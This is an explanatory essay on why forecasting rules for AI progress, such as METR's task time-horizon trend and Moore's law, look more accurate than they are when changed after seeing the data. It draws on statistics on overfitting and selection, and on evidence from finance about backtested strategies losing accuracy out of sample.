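# Testing forecasting rules for AI trends that were changed after seeing the data

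## What is a forecasting rule, and what counts as changing it after the fact?

A forecasting rule is a fixed procedure that turns the data available at one date into a forecast for a later date. Most of the rules people use to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) consist of plotting some measure of ability against time, fitting a line to the points, and extending the line. The best-known example comes from METR, a research nonprofit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the length of software task an AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They extended the trend to forecast that AI would be able to do month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

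Forecasters revise their rules as new AI models come out. Someone who sees that the latest points lie above the trend line may steepen it, drop the oldest points or replace the line with a curve. A change is post hoc if it alters a rule's form, data, window, target or scoring after the forecaster has seen data that the change helps to fit. Some post-hoc changes are real improvements. But a change chosen because it brings the line closer to known points will fit those points better whether or not it improves the forecasts, so the closer fit is only weak evidence of improvement.

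### The parts of a rule

A phrase like "doubles every seven months" leaves out most of the rule behind it. Written out in full, a rule has seven parts:

- the target quantity, meaning what exactly the forecast is about
- the data included, such as which AI models or which computer chips count
- the starting date of the series
- the functional form, for instance a straight line, an exponential or a curve that bends
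- the fitting method, which picks the numbers in that form from the data (least squares, the usual one, picks the line with the smallest total of squared misses)
- the error band, the range in which the forecaster expects the outcome to fall
- the scoring, or how the forecaster will measure the miss once the outcome is known

The choice of starting date alone can change a forecast a great deal. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) fitted an exponential from three starting dates, any of which an analyst could defend. The doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over a year, a 196-day doubling time multiplies task length by less than 4, and an 89-day doubling time by about 17.

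### Refitting a rule and changing it

Refitting means running the same rule on more data. METR's seven-month figure has changed this way. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) quotes it as 212 days, Kwa and colleagues give 207, and it was 196 after METR added models from late 2025. The procedure stayed essentially the same, so its past errors are still a guide to its future errors.

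Changing the rule means altering one of its parts, such as starting in 2024 instead of 2019 or replacing the straight line with a curve (whether the METR trend needs a curve is disputed). The changed rule has no track record yet, even if it keeps the old name.

Redefining the target changes what the numbers measure. METR did this openly in January 2026, when it enlarged its set of test tasks from 170 to 228. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that for one version of the older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better test. Such a change can have a large effect on how a forecast scores. A forecaster who had predicted 140 minutes for GPT-5 would have been almost exactly right on the old tasks but about a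 third too low on the new ones.

A forecaster can also reinterpret a miss as a hit without changing the rule, by reading the old forecast more generously or picking the outcome that suits it. This is hard to spot because the published rule stays the same.

### Moore's law

Moore's law went through several of these changes. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast how many components a chip would need for the lowest cost per component. Adding components spread the cost of the package over more of them, but past some point defects ruined too many chips. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the lowest-cost number at 50, observed that it had roughly doubled each year, and expected the rate to stay nearly constant for at least ten years. That gave 65,000 components by 1975. According to IEEE Spectrum's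 *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the plotted trend had five points. Moore gave no error band and no way of scoring the forecast.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, revised the rate in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He reported that complexity had doubled about every year, and split the growth into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, for a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, chiefly layouts that wasted less space. Moore argued that this cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

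This is a more defensible way to change a rule than most. The new slope applied only to future years, so it did not improve the fit to the old points, and Moore gave a reason for it that others could check. The Computer History Museum's *1965* page gives another reason, which is that the newer data included more microprocessors, and these were less dense than memory chips. If so, the revision was partly a response to the data.

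Ilkka Tuomi gives a harsher reading in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, arguing that Moore changed the quantity being forecast as well as its growth rate. The 1965 forecast was for the chip with the lowest cost per component, while the 1975 curve tracked the most complex chip anyone could make. Tuomi also disputes that the 1965 forecast came true. Moore's last data point was a 16,384-bit memory chip that Intel was about to introduce and soon withdrew. By Tuomi's account, Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components but then calculated as though it had 64,000, close to the predicted 65,000. Intel's first 64-kilobit memory device came out in 1979.

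If the chip had 16,000 to 32,000 components, Moore's forecast of thousandfold growth over the decade was too high by a factor of two to four. That put the industry one or two years behind schedule. Many people would call that a good forecast, but Moore had not said in 1965 what would count as one, so anyone judging it in 1975 could choose a standard after seeing the result.

The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, did not come from Moore. Tuomi quotes him telling an interviewer, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." The figure seems to have come from a colleague at Intel who combined the two-year doubling of components with rising clock speeds, which makes it a claim about processing performance. Writers then applied it to transistor counts, computing power in general and the price of computing. On its website in 2002, Intel attributed the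 18-month figure to the 1965 article and said the law still held.

A calculation by Tuomi shows how much these versions differ. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every 18 months gives about 1.5 billion by 2000, and doubling every two years gives about 52 million. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million. Tuomi concludes that Moore's law was never valid. That seems too strong for the two-year version, which comes close to the Pentium 4's count, although growth along the way was irregular. Within Intel's processor families, the doubling time rose from about 22 months in the first decade to about 54 months in the Pentium years. Yet Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* fits a doubling every 2.2 years to transistor density from 1994 to 2002, much of it the same period. A defender of the law can cite either transistors per processor or transistors per area, depending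 on which did better.

### Reading a doubling time from a chart

If a quantity starts at y₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

y = y₀ × 2^(t/D)

Taking logarithms to base 2 of both sides gives

log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/D

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, exponential growth is therefore a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, which forecasters call superexponential growth, the line bends upwards.

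*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings, in 35 months, which gives a doubling time of 4.7 months. However, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. The doubling time is 5.6 months with the 5-hour figure and 3.5 months with the 66-hour figure. A line fitted through many models depends less on any one of them, but the newest model is still at the end of the line, where a single point affects the slope most.

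### METR's time horizon

The quantity in that example is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that an AI is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR builds the trend in stages.

The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from picking out the right file, which takes a person seconds, to projects that take many hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length. Each AI attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or failure.

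For each AI, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. The fit picks two numbers for each AI, β and h. β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that with only two numbers, the curve cannot adjust its top and bottom separately, so an AI's progress on tasks it rarely solves can lower its estimated 80% horizon.

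The last step is to fit the trend line. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of h on release date, using models from GPT-2 in 2019 (2 seconds) to OpenAI's o3 in 2025 (110 minutes), and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons themselves. The earlier steps therefore don't force the points onto a line.

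The forecasting target has changed since then. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the set had too few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The news item gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, but it was seven. This error is much like the one that attributed an 18-month doubling time to Moore.

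### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea behind it. An S-shaped curve again links ability to success, but a benchmark's difficulty is estimated from AI models' scores rather than from how long tasks take people. A model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can be used to estimate which benchmarks are harder and to compare two models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Methodology*). When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one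 doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so adding a new benchmark can change an old model's score without any retesting. Anyone checking an old ECI forecast therefore has to say which edition of the index they are using.

### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

Data are in-sample if the forecaster used them to choose or fit the rule, and out-of-sample otherwise. In an example from Tuomi, an exponential fitted to Intel's processors from 1971 to 2000 comes within about 18% of the Pentium 4's transistor count. But the Pentium 4 was one of the points in the fit, and a heavily weighted one. Tuomi notes that the error would have been larger if the curve had been fitted only to the earlier chips and then used to predict the Pentium 4, as a real forecaster would have had to do.

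One remedy is to hold some data back. When Ho and colleagues wanted to convert capability scores into time horizons, they fitted the conversion on about 60% of the models and checked it on the other 40%. This is a mild out-of-sample test, since the held-back models were not all newer than the rest. They also noticed that scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath seemed to track time horizons more closely than their own index did. They distrusted this result because only about ten models had both measurements, and a very close match is easy to get with so few points.

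Overfitting means fitting a rule to the accidents of past data, so that its error is larger on new data than on old. Every series contains accidents, such as a lucky test run or a batch of tasks that happened to suit one model. A rule with enough adjustable parts can match all of them, and so can a simple rule if the forecaster keeps adjusting it by hand. Matching them doesn't help predict the next model's results, which will have accidents of their own. A forecaster who changes a rule to match the latest points can therefore expect it to beat the old rule on those points even if the change is worthless, so a better fit there doesn't show that the new rule forecasts better.

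## Why does a rule adjusted to past data look better than it is?

A rule's record on past data can look too good for two reasons. The first is fitting, which uses the data to set the numbers in a rule, such as the slope of a line, so the rule partly matches noise. The second is selection, which uses the data to choose between rules, so the winner's lead is usually partly luck. Statisticians can work out the size of both effects if the forecaster fixed the list of rules beforehand. Forecasters of AI trends rarely do this, and tend to think of a new rule after looking at the chart, which is much harder to correct for.

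### How fitting hides error

Suppose that some measure of AI ability, such as the logarithm of the time horizon, follows a true trend f plus noise. The score of model i, released on date xᵢ, is then

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where the noise εᵢ averages zero, has variance s² and is independent from one model to the next. A forecaster fits a rule to n of these points and gets a fitted value ŷᵢ for each. The training error is the average of the squared misses, (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)².

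Now imagine rerunning history with the same trend and release dates but fresh noise, and scoring the old fitted rule on the new points y′ᵢ. The lecture notes by Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), *Modeling Basics*, derive how much worse the rule will do. At each date, the expected squared misses are

fresh point: s² + E(f − ŷ)²

training point: s² + E(f − ŷ)² − 2 Cov(y, ŷ)

The two differ only in the covariance, which measures how much the fitted value moves with the point. A point that happens to be high pulls the line up towards itself, which shrinks the miss at that point. A fresh point at the same date had no influence on the line, so its miss does not shrink.

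In a linear regression with p parameters, these covariances add up to ps² over all the points. On average, then, error on fresh data exceeds training error by

2ps²/n

The gap grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of points. In the extreme case, p equals n and the curve runs through every point, so the training error is zero. The error on fresh data is then 2s², twice the error of someone who knew the true trend.

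If the rule has the right form, its training error is as far below the noise level as its error on fresh data is above it. Abu-Mostafa's slide *Learning curves for linear regression* gives the training error as s²(1 − p/n) and the error on fresh data as s²(1 + p/n), where s² is the noise variance, p is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of data points. So half of the gap comes from the rule looking too accurate on past data, and the other half comes from worse predictions, because the line has followed some of the noise.

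### Fifteen models, projected one year ahead

The 2ps²/n formula covers new points at the old dates. A forecast is for a later date, where the harm is greater. A small error in the slope hardly matters in the middle of the data, but it matters more and more as the line runs on beyond them. For a straight line, the expected squared miss at a new date x₀ is

s² × [1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

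where x̄ is the average release date. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data.

In a simple example, 15 models are released one per quarter over three and a half years, and their true trend is a straight line. Counted in quarters from the middle release, the dates run from −7 to 7, and their squares add up to 280. One year after the last model is quarter 11, where a fitted line has an expected squared error of s² × (1 + 1/15 + 121/280), or 1.50 s². A quadratic has one more parameter, for the bend, and uncertainty in the bend adds a term that grows with roughly the fourth power of distance from the middle. At quarter 11 that term is 2.54 s², which brings the total to 4.04 s².

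The table also includes a straight line fitted to only the last seven models, because dropping old points is a common way to change a rule. All figures are expected squared misses in units of s².

| Where the rule is scored | Line, all 15 models | Quadratic, all 15 models | Line, last 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The points used to fit it | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Fresh points, same dates | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
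| One year after the last model | 1.50 | 4.04 | 2.89 |
| Two years after the last model | 1.87 | 12.19 | 5.46 |

The plain line through all 15 models looks worst on the points used for fitting but is best everywhere else. Although the quadratic looked about 8% better than the line on the old data, its expected squared error a year ahead is 2.7 times as large. If the noise is typically half a doubling, the line misses by a factor of about 1.5 a year ahead and the quadratic by a factor of 2. After two years the factors are about 1.6 and 3.4.

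The line does better in the example because the true trend is straight. If the trend really bends, the line has a bias that the quadratic avoids, and this bias also grows with distance. The quadratic then forecasts better on average if the true curvature is larger than the standard error of the estimated curvature. For this to happen with noise of half a doubling and an average doubling time of five months, the doubling time would have to fall from about 6.1 months to about 4.2 months over the period. METR's fits from 2019 and from 2024 differ by more than that, so a forecaster who adds a bend may well be right. But the forecaster knows only the estimated curvature, and with 15 noisy points that estimate is typically off by as much as the threshold.

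The calculation also assumes that each model's noise is independent. But AI models are tested on the same tasks and often build on the same predecessors, so 15 of them probably provide less information about the slope than 15 independent models would. If so, real forecasts will miss by more than the table suggests.

### The best of many worthless rules

Selection can make a rule look good even if it has no adjustable numbers. Suppose a forecaster compares K changed rules, none of which really forecasts better than the baseline rule, and scores each by how far it beats the baseline on past data. The scores then differ only by luck. If they are independent and normally distributed, and scaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, a rule picked in advance will score zero on average, but the best of K will score well above zero.

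*Expected values of normal order statistics* gives the expected top score as 1.42 for 8 rules, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. For 100 rules it is 2.51, half the expected distance between the highest and lowest scores that Cook (2026) calculates in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. A single rule picked in advance would have about an 8% chance of reaching 1.42 and a 0.6% chance of reaching 2.51. The winning rule's score will therefore impress a reader who doesn't know about the other rules, but the rule's expected advantage on new data is zero.

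The top score rises slowly after the first few rules. Its average for K rules is at most √(2 ln K), a bound that Gwern discusses in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Going from one rule to 8 adds 1.42 to the average, while going from 8 to 100 adds only 1.09 more. So trying just a few variants already introduces much of the bias.

The variants that AI forecasters try share most of their data, so they are far from independent. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected top score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so the best of 8 variants has an expected score of about 0.71. Counting variants can therefore exaggerate the problem.

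### How many variants a data series can bear

Investors choose trading strategies in much the same way, using backtests, which apply a strategy to past dates as if the later data were unknown. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how long a backtest must be for a given number of variants. It measures performance by the annual Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return.

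A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Its estimated ratio over y years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, so luck fades as the record grows. The best of N independent worthless strategies should therefore show a ratio of about M/√y, where M is the expected maximum of N standard normal scores. Setting this equal to some ratio R that would impress an investor, and solving for y, gives the minimum backtest length:

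y = (M/R)², which is less than 2 ln N / R²

For R = 1, no more than 45 independent variants can be tested on five years of data, and only seven on two years. With more variants, the best one has an expected ratio above 1 even if all of them are worthless.

With 45 independent variants and five years of data, the chance that at least one reaches a ratio of 1 is about 44%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk near the limit when they say that going past 45 variants makes such a false success almost guaranteed. They also say that meeting the minimum length is necessary but not sufficient to avoid overfitting.

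The 5-year and 2-year figures don't apply directly to AI, because a time-horizon series is a steep trend with a few new points each quarter, not a stream of daily returns. But variants multiply in the same way. Bailey and colleagues note that a strategy with seven on/off settings has 128 versions. Even if all of them are worthless, the best should show a Sharpe ratio above 2.6 on one year of data. An AI forecasting rule with seven parts and two defensible options for each also has 128 versions, all of which might look simple when written down.

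Bailey and colleagues also ran the search on meaningless data, 1,000 daily prices generated at random. They looked for the best monthly trading rule among 8,800 combinations of the day of purchase, the holding period, the loss at which to sell and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a significance test that didn't account for the search gave a probability of less than 1% that its true ratio was below zero.

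In another of their simulations, they generated many random series, picked the one that did best in the first half, and followed it through the second half. The winners' Sharpe ratios averaged about 1.7 in the first half and zero in the second. When they used series in which gains tend to reverse, the winners' second-half ratios were negative on average. Something similar could happen with AI trends if a company releases a model earlier than planned. The model would appear above the trend, and the following months would look slow. A forecaster who had steepened the trend line to match the early release would then miss by more than one who had left it alone.

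Selection can make a rule look better than it is even when each person tries only one. Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud in which a manager emails market forecasts to a long list of investors. Each month the manager tells half of them that prices will rise and half that they will fall, then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast. The few who remain have seen only correct forecasts. The same arithmetic applies, without any dishonesty, when dozens of people publish AI forecasts with different rules and readers remember the one that did best.

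It is unclear how much adjusting rules to past data inflates confidence in published AI forecasts. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) adapts a correction from finance and applies it to several of them. Before doing the calculation, Saks predicted that the correction would widen the error band on Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of artificial general intelligence by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285. Saks acknowledges that forecasters rarely disclose how many rules they tried, and that AI progress does not behave like the steady, independent returns that the financial formula assumes. The 1.285 figure is therefore a weak estimate, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect must be enormous.

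### One analysis, chosen after seeing the data

A rule adjusted to past data can look better than it is even if the forecaster fitted only one new rule. The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why in *The garden of forking paths*. They think that most researchers run a single test but settle its details after seeing the data, and would have settled them differently if the data had been different. Some researchers instead fix their test in advance, and a few run many tests and report the best. Gelman and Loken write the result of a test as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ(y) stands for all the choices in the analysis, written as a function of y because they depend on the data.

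Gelman and Loken give the example of a 2013 psychology study by Beall and Tracy, which found that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied to critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that many results would have fitted the hypothesis, such as an effect for pink alone or for red alone. Beall and Tracy could also have chosen different days to compare. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Each choice can seem like the only sensible one to a researcher who has seen just one dataset.

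AI forecasting offers the same kind of choices. Suppose the last five models lie above the trend, and a forecaster fits a new line starting in 2024 and reports that progress has sped up. If those models had fallen below the trend, the forecaster might have fitted a curve that levels off, or argued that the test tasks had become unrepresentative. The forecaster fitted only one rule, but different data would have led to a different rule that also fit well.

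Choosing a test after seeing the data can double the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the true trend is straight, and a forecaster tests for acceleration if the points happen to bend upward or for slowdown if they bend downward, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Random scatter has a 5% chance of producing a false acceleration and a 5% chance of producing a false slowdown, so the total chance of a false alarm is 10%, even though the forecaster runs only one test.

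For this reason, counting the analyses a researcher ran is not enough. The American Statistical Association said in 2016 that readers need to know that number. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but added that they also need to know which analyses the researcher would have done if the data had been different. Researchers rarely record this and may not know it themselves.

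A forecaster could argue that a rule should change when the data visibly bend. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this argument, but they object to treating the resulting fit as if the rule had come first. They also say that forking paths matter little when real effects are large and measurements are precise. By that standard, the long-run growth in time horizons is safe, because the increase is too large for any choice of starting date or curve to reduce it to noise. A change of slope over the last handful of models is a much smaller effect, so those choices can easily determine whether an analysis finds one.

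### How quickly small freedoms add up

Statisticians call these open choices researcher degrees of freedom. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term and measured the effects of a few such choices. The researchers began with a real experiment on 20 students and used these freedoms to get a "statistically significant" result that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth.

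Simmons and colleagues then simulated experiments in which no effect existed. The basic design had two groups of 20 people, and every observation was drawn at random from the same normal distribution. A researcher with one fixed test at the 5% level would find a false effect 5% of the time. They let the simulated researcher use one or more of four common freedoms, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant across 15,000 samples.

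| Freedom | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two correlated outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 people per group if the first result was not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or letting the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Running three conditions and reporting any two or all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and sample size together | 14.4% |
| Outcome measure, sample size and gender together | 30.9% |
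| All four together | 60.7% |

None of the four freedoms raises the false-positive rate dramatically on its own. If they gave four independent chances of a false positive, the combined rate would be about 36%. The actual rate is much higher because the researcher can try each outcome measure with each adjustment and each choice of conditions. Simmons and colleagues think the real problem may be worse, since they left out other common freedoms such as excluding outliers.

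Each freedom has a counterpart in AI forecasting. A forecaster can use the 50% or the 80% time horizon, wait for one more model before publishing, adjust for the kind of task, or leave out older models. The percentages in the table come from small psychology experiments and would be different for trend lines. But a forecaster who made four reasonable choices after seeing their effects should not assume that the total effect is small because each individual effect is small.

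### What AIC, BIC and cross-validation correct

Forecasters who know about overfitting often check a new curve with the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both add a penalty for parameters to a measure of fit, and the rule with the lowest total wins. As Reschenhofer et al. (2013) write it in *Non-monotonic penalizing for the number of structural breaks*,

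AIC = n log(RSS/n) + 2p

where RSS is the sum of the squared misses. BIC replaces 2p with p log n, which is a heavier penalty once there are eight or more points.

These penalties address the optimism that comes from fitting. In the example with 15 models, the quadratic always has a smaller RSS than the line, but AIC selects it only if its RSS is at least 12.5% smaller, and BIC only if it is at least 16.5% smaller. This helps, but it is a fairly weak safeguard with so few points. If the true trend is straight, noise alone will still lead AIC to select the quadratic about 20% of the time and BIC about 15% of the time. How much this mistake hurts the forecast depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. The unnecessary bend adds only 0.07 s² to the expected squared miss at the old dates, but 2.54 s² a year later.

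Cross-validation needs fewer assumptions. The forecaster divides the data into, say, five parts, fits the rule on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until the rule has been scored on every part. The average score estimates the rule's error on new data of the same kind. Tibshirani and Wasserman note that this method assumes the points are independent draws from one distribution. A growing trend violates that assumption.

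Choosing the rule with the best corrected score brings back some of the optimism. Each corrected score may be right on average, but the lowest of many tends to be too low. *Excess Optimism* (Tibshirani and Rosset, 2016) shows that the size of this extra optimism depends on the list of candidates. If they form a nested sequence, such as a line, a quadratic and a cubic, the extra optimism is limited. With no real signal, it is equivalent to at most 10 parameters however long the sequence is, although that would still be a lot for 15 points. If the forecaster can freely include or leave out each of p variables, the extra optimism keeps growing as p increases. The paper cites Leo Breiman's estimate of about 0.84 ps² in total squared error, again with no signal.

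Break dates are a particular problem because software that finds the date at which a trend changed tries every possible date, yet the forecaster may count the break as one parameter or none. If the trend can jump at the break, the correct AIC penalty for the date is 6, the same as for three ordinary parameters. Reschenhofer et al. say that even this penalty makes AIC only slightly stricter. They also describe an earlier simulation in which ordinary AIC "performed very badly" at choosing the number of breaks, while BIC did reasonably well as long as the errors were not correlated over time.

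All three methods compare only the candidates that the forecaster lists. Bailey and colleagues give the example of a researcher who needs a model to pass an AIC-based check with a 5% false-positive rate. If the researcher tries 20 worthless models, one should pass, and its AIC value will not reflect the other 19 attempts. Similarly, if a forecaster notices a bend in 2024 and adds "a new slope from 2024" to the list, AIC includes a penalty for the extra slope but not for choosing it after seeing the data. Cross-validation doesn't correct for that choice either. It holds back some points while fitting the slope, but the forecaster has already used those points to decide where the new slope should begin. Formal tests can correct for a long list of rules, but only if someone can write down the whole list, including the rules that other data would have suggested.

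## How much accuracy do adjusted rules lose on new data in other fields?

Without a record of the rules a forecaster tried, nobody can calculate how much of the chosen rule's apparent accuracy was luck. Researchers can still measure how much accuracy the rule loses by testing it on data its makers had not seen. The largest studies of this kind come from finance, where academics and banks have published hundreds of rules for predicting returns. In these studies, performance typically falls by a quarter to three-quarters, and some rules predict worse than a simple average. Rules that their makers tested on held-back data have done much better.

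### Published stock-return predictors

A return predictor is a feature of a company, such as its recent share-price growth, that investors can use to pick stocks likely to beat others. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 published studies. For most predictors, it tested a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. The average portfolio gained 0.58% a month over the periods the original studies covered.

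On average, studies were published 56 months after their data ended. Data from those months could test a predictor before many investors knew about it. Returns in that period were 26% lower than in the original sample, and after publication they were 58% lower. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that overfitting and similar biases could explain, since some investors would have seen drafts and started trading early. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it until prices adjusted. In support of this, they found that trading in the relevant stocks rose after publication, and that returns fell less where the stocks were costly to trade.

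Returns fell most for the predictors with the best original returns. Before publication, a predictor whose original return was one standard deviation above average lost an extra 0.21 percentage points of monthly return. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would traders who discovered the most profitable predictors early.

The 26% figure has a standard error of around 10 percentage points, according to Chen and Zimmermann (2022) in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 46%. They prefer to compare the strength of published results with what chance would produce. Of their 207 predictors, 74 had an average return more than four standard errors from zero, which should happen by luck about once in 16,000 tries. From comparisons like this, they conclude that selection explains only 10–15% of published returns. They also warn that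 this branch of finance may have unusually little selection bias, since its researchers share the same data and use simple, standard methods.

Published stock-return predictors backed by a theory did no better on later data than predictors found by mechanical search. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared published predictors with strategies drawn from a set of 29,000 built from accounting data, keeping those that looked statistically significant over the same period as the published study. The two groups had similar returns afterwards, whether the published predictor was based on a theory about risk, a theory about investors' mistakes or no theory.

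Researchers disagree about how much of the fall comes from overfitting and how much from trading. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 predictors and found that their Sharpe ratios dropped by 43% on average after publication. They then tested which features, known in advance, went with a larger drop. Publication year explained 30% of the variation, with newer predictors losing more, which fits either explanation. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%, and ease of trading added almost nothing. The signs that mattered were the number of steps needed to calculate the predictor and how much the original result depended on a few stocks or observations. The statistical significance of the original result was only a weak guide to the size of the drop.

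### Strategies that banks sold

Performance fell more for strategies that banks marketed to clients based on a backtest. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez followed 215 of them, which had an average of 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live results. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio was 73%, according to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018). LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives the median ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. Only 18 strategies did at least as well live as in their backtest, and 65 had a negative ratio. The fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest.

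The financial crisis of 2008–09 could have caused some of this. To check, Suhonen and colleagues compared only the three years on either side of each launch. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall in this comparison was 62%, and that 65 strategies still had negative live ratios.

Even a strategy that wasn't overfitted can disappoint if it is launched after an unusually good period. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied 1,726 marketed strategies from ten institutions. Adjusted to a common level of risk, they returned an average of 4.1% in the year before launch and 1.0% in the year after. When Liu compared each strategy with others of the same type, such as those that bet on recent winners, the backtests lost most of their apparent power to predict live returns. This suggests that the backtests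 had mainly recorded good conditions for the whole type. Returns fell by over four percentage points more for strategies launched after the strongest conditions than for those launched after the weakest.

A forecaster who steepens a trend line just after a surprising run of AI models takes the same risk.

### Predicting the stock market as a whole

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, looked at attempts to forecast the equity premium, the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. They had a natural baseline rule, which was to forecast that next year's premium would equal its historical average. For each variable in the literature, they fitted a rule on the data available at a given date, forecast the next year, added that year to the data and repeated. They scored the rules with

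R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the rule) / (mean squared error of the historical average)

plus a penalty for extra variables. A negative R² means that the rule did worse than the average. The table shows the five annual rules that were statistically significant in-sample, including a "kitchen sink" rule that used nearly all the variables at once.

| Rule based on | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
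|---|---|---|
| Ratio of companies' book value to market value | 3.2% | −1.8% or slightly better |
| Ratio of investment to capital | 6.6% | −1.8% |
| Net share issues | 8.2% | −5.1% |
| Shares as a fraction of all securities issued | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| Nearly all variables together | 13.8% | −139% |

The first two rules came close to matching the historical average, with out-of-sample R² values of −1.72% and −1.77%. The kitchen-sink rule fit the data best but forecast worst by far, with a typical error about six percentage points a year larger than that of the historical average. Switching each year to whichever combination of variables had forecast best up to then did not help much either. When Welch and Goyal tried this, the out-of-sample R² was −22.5%.

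Data from later years can easily leak into a test. One variable uses estimated weights to compare households' consumption with their wealth and income. Its out-of-sample R² was 16.8% when the weights were estimated from the whole period, including years after each forecast, but −4.3% when they were estimated only from data available at the time.

Critics objected that tests like these have low power, so a rule that works can fail them because it has too little data to fit. Welch and Goyal replied that such a rule should forecast badly at first and improve as data accumulate. Most of the rules did the opposite, and many owed their early success to the oil shock of 1973–75.

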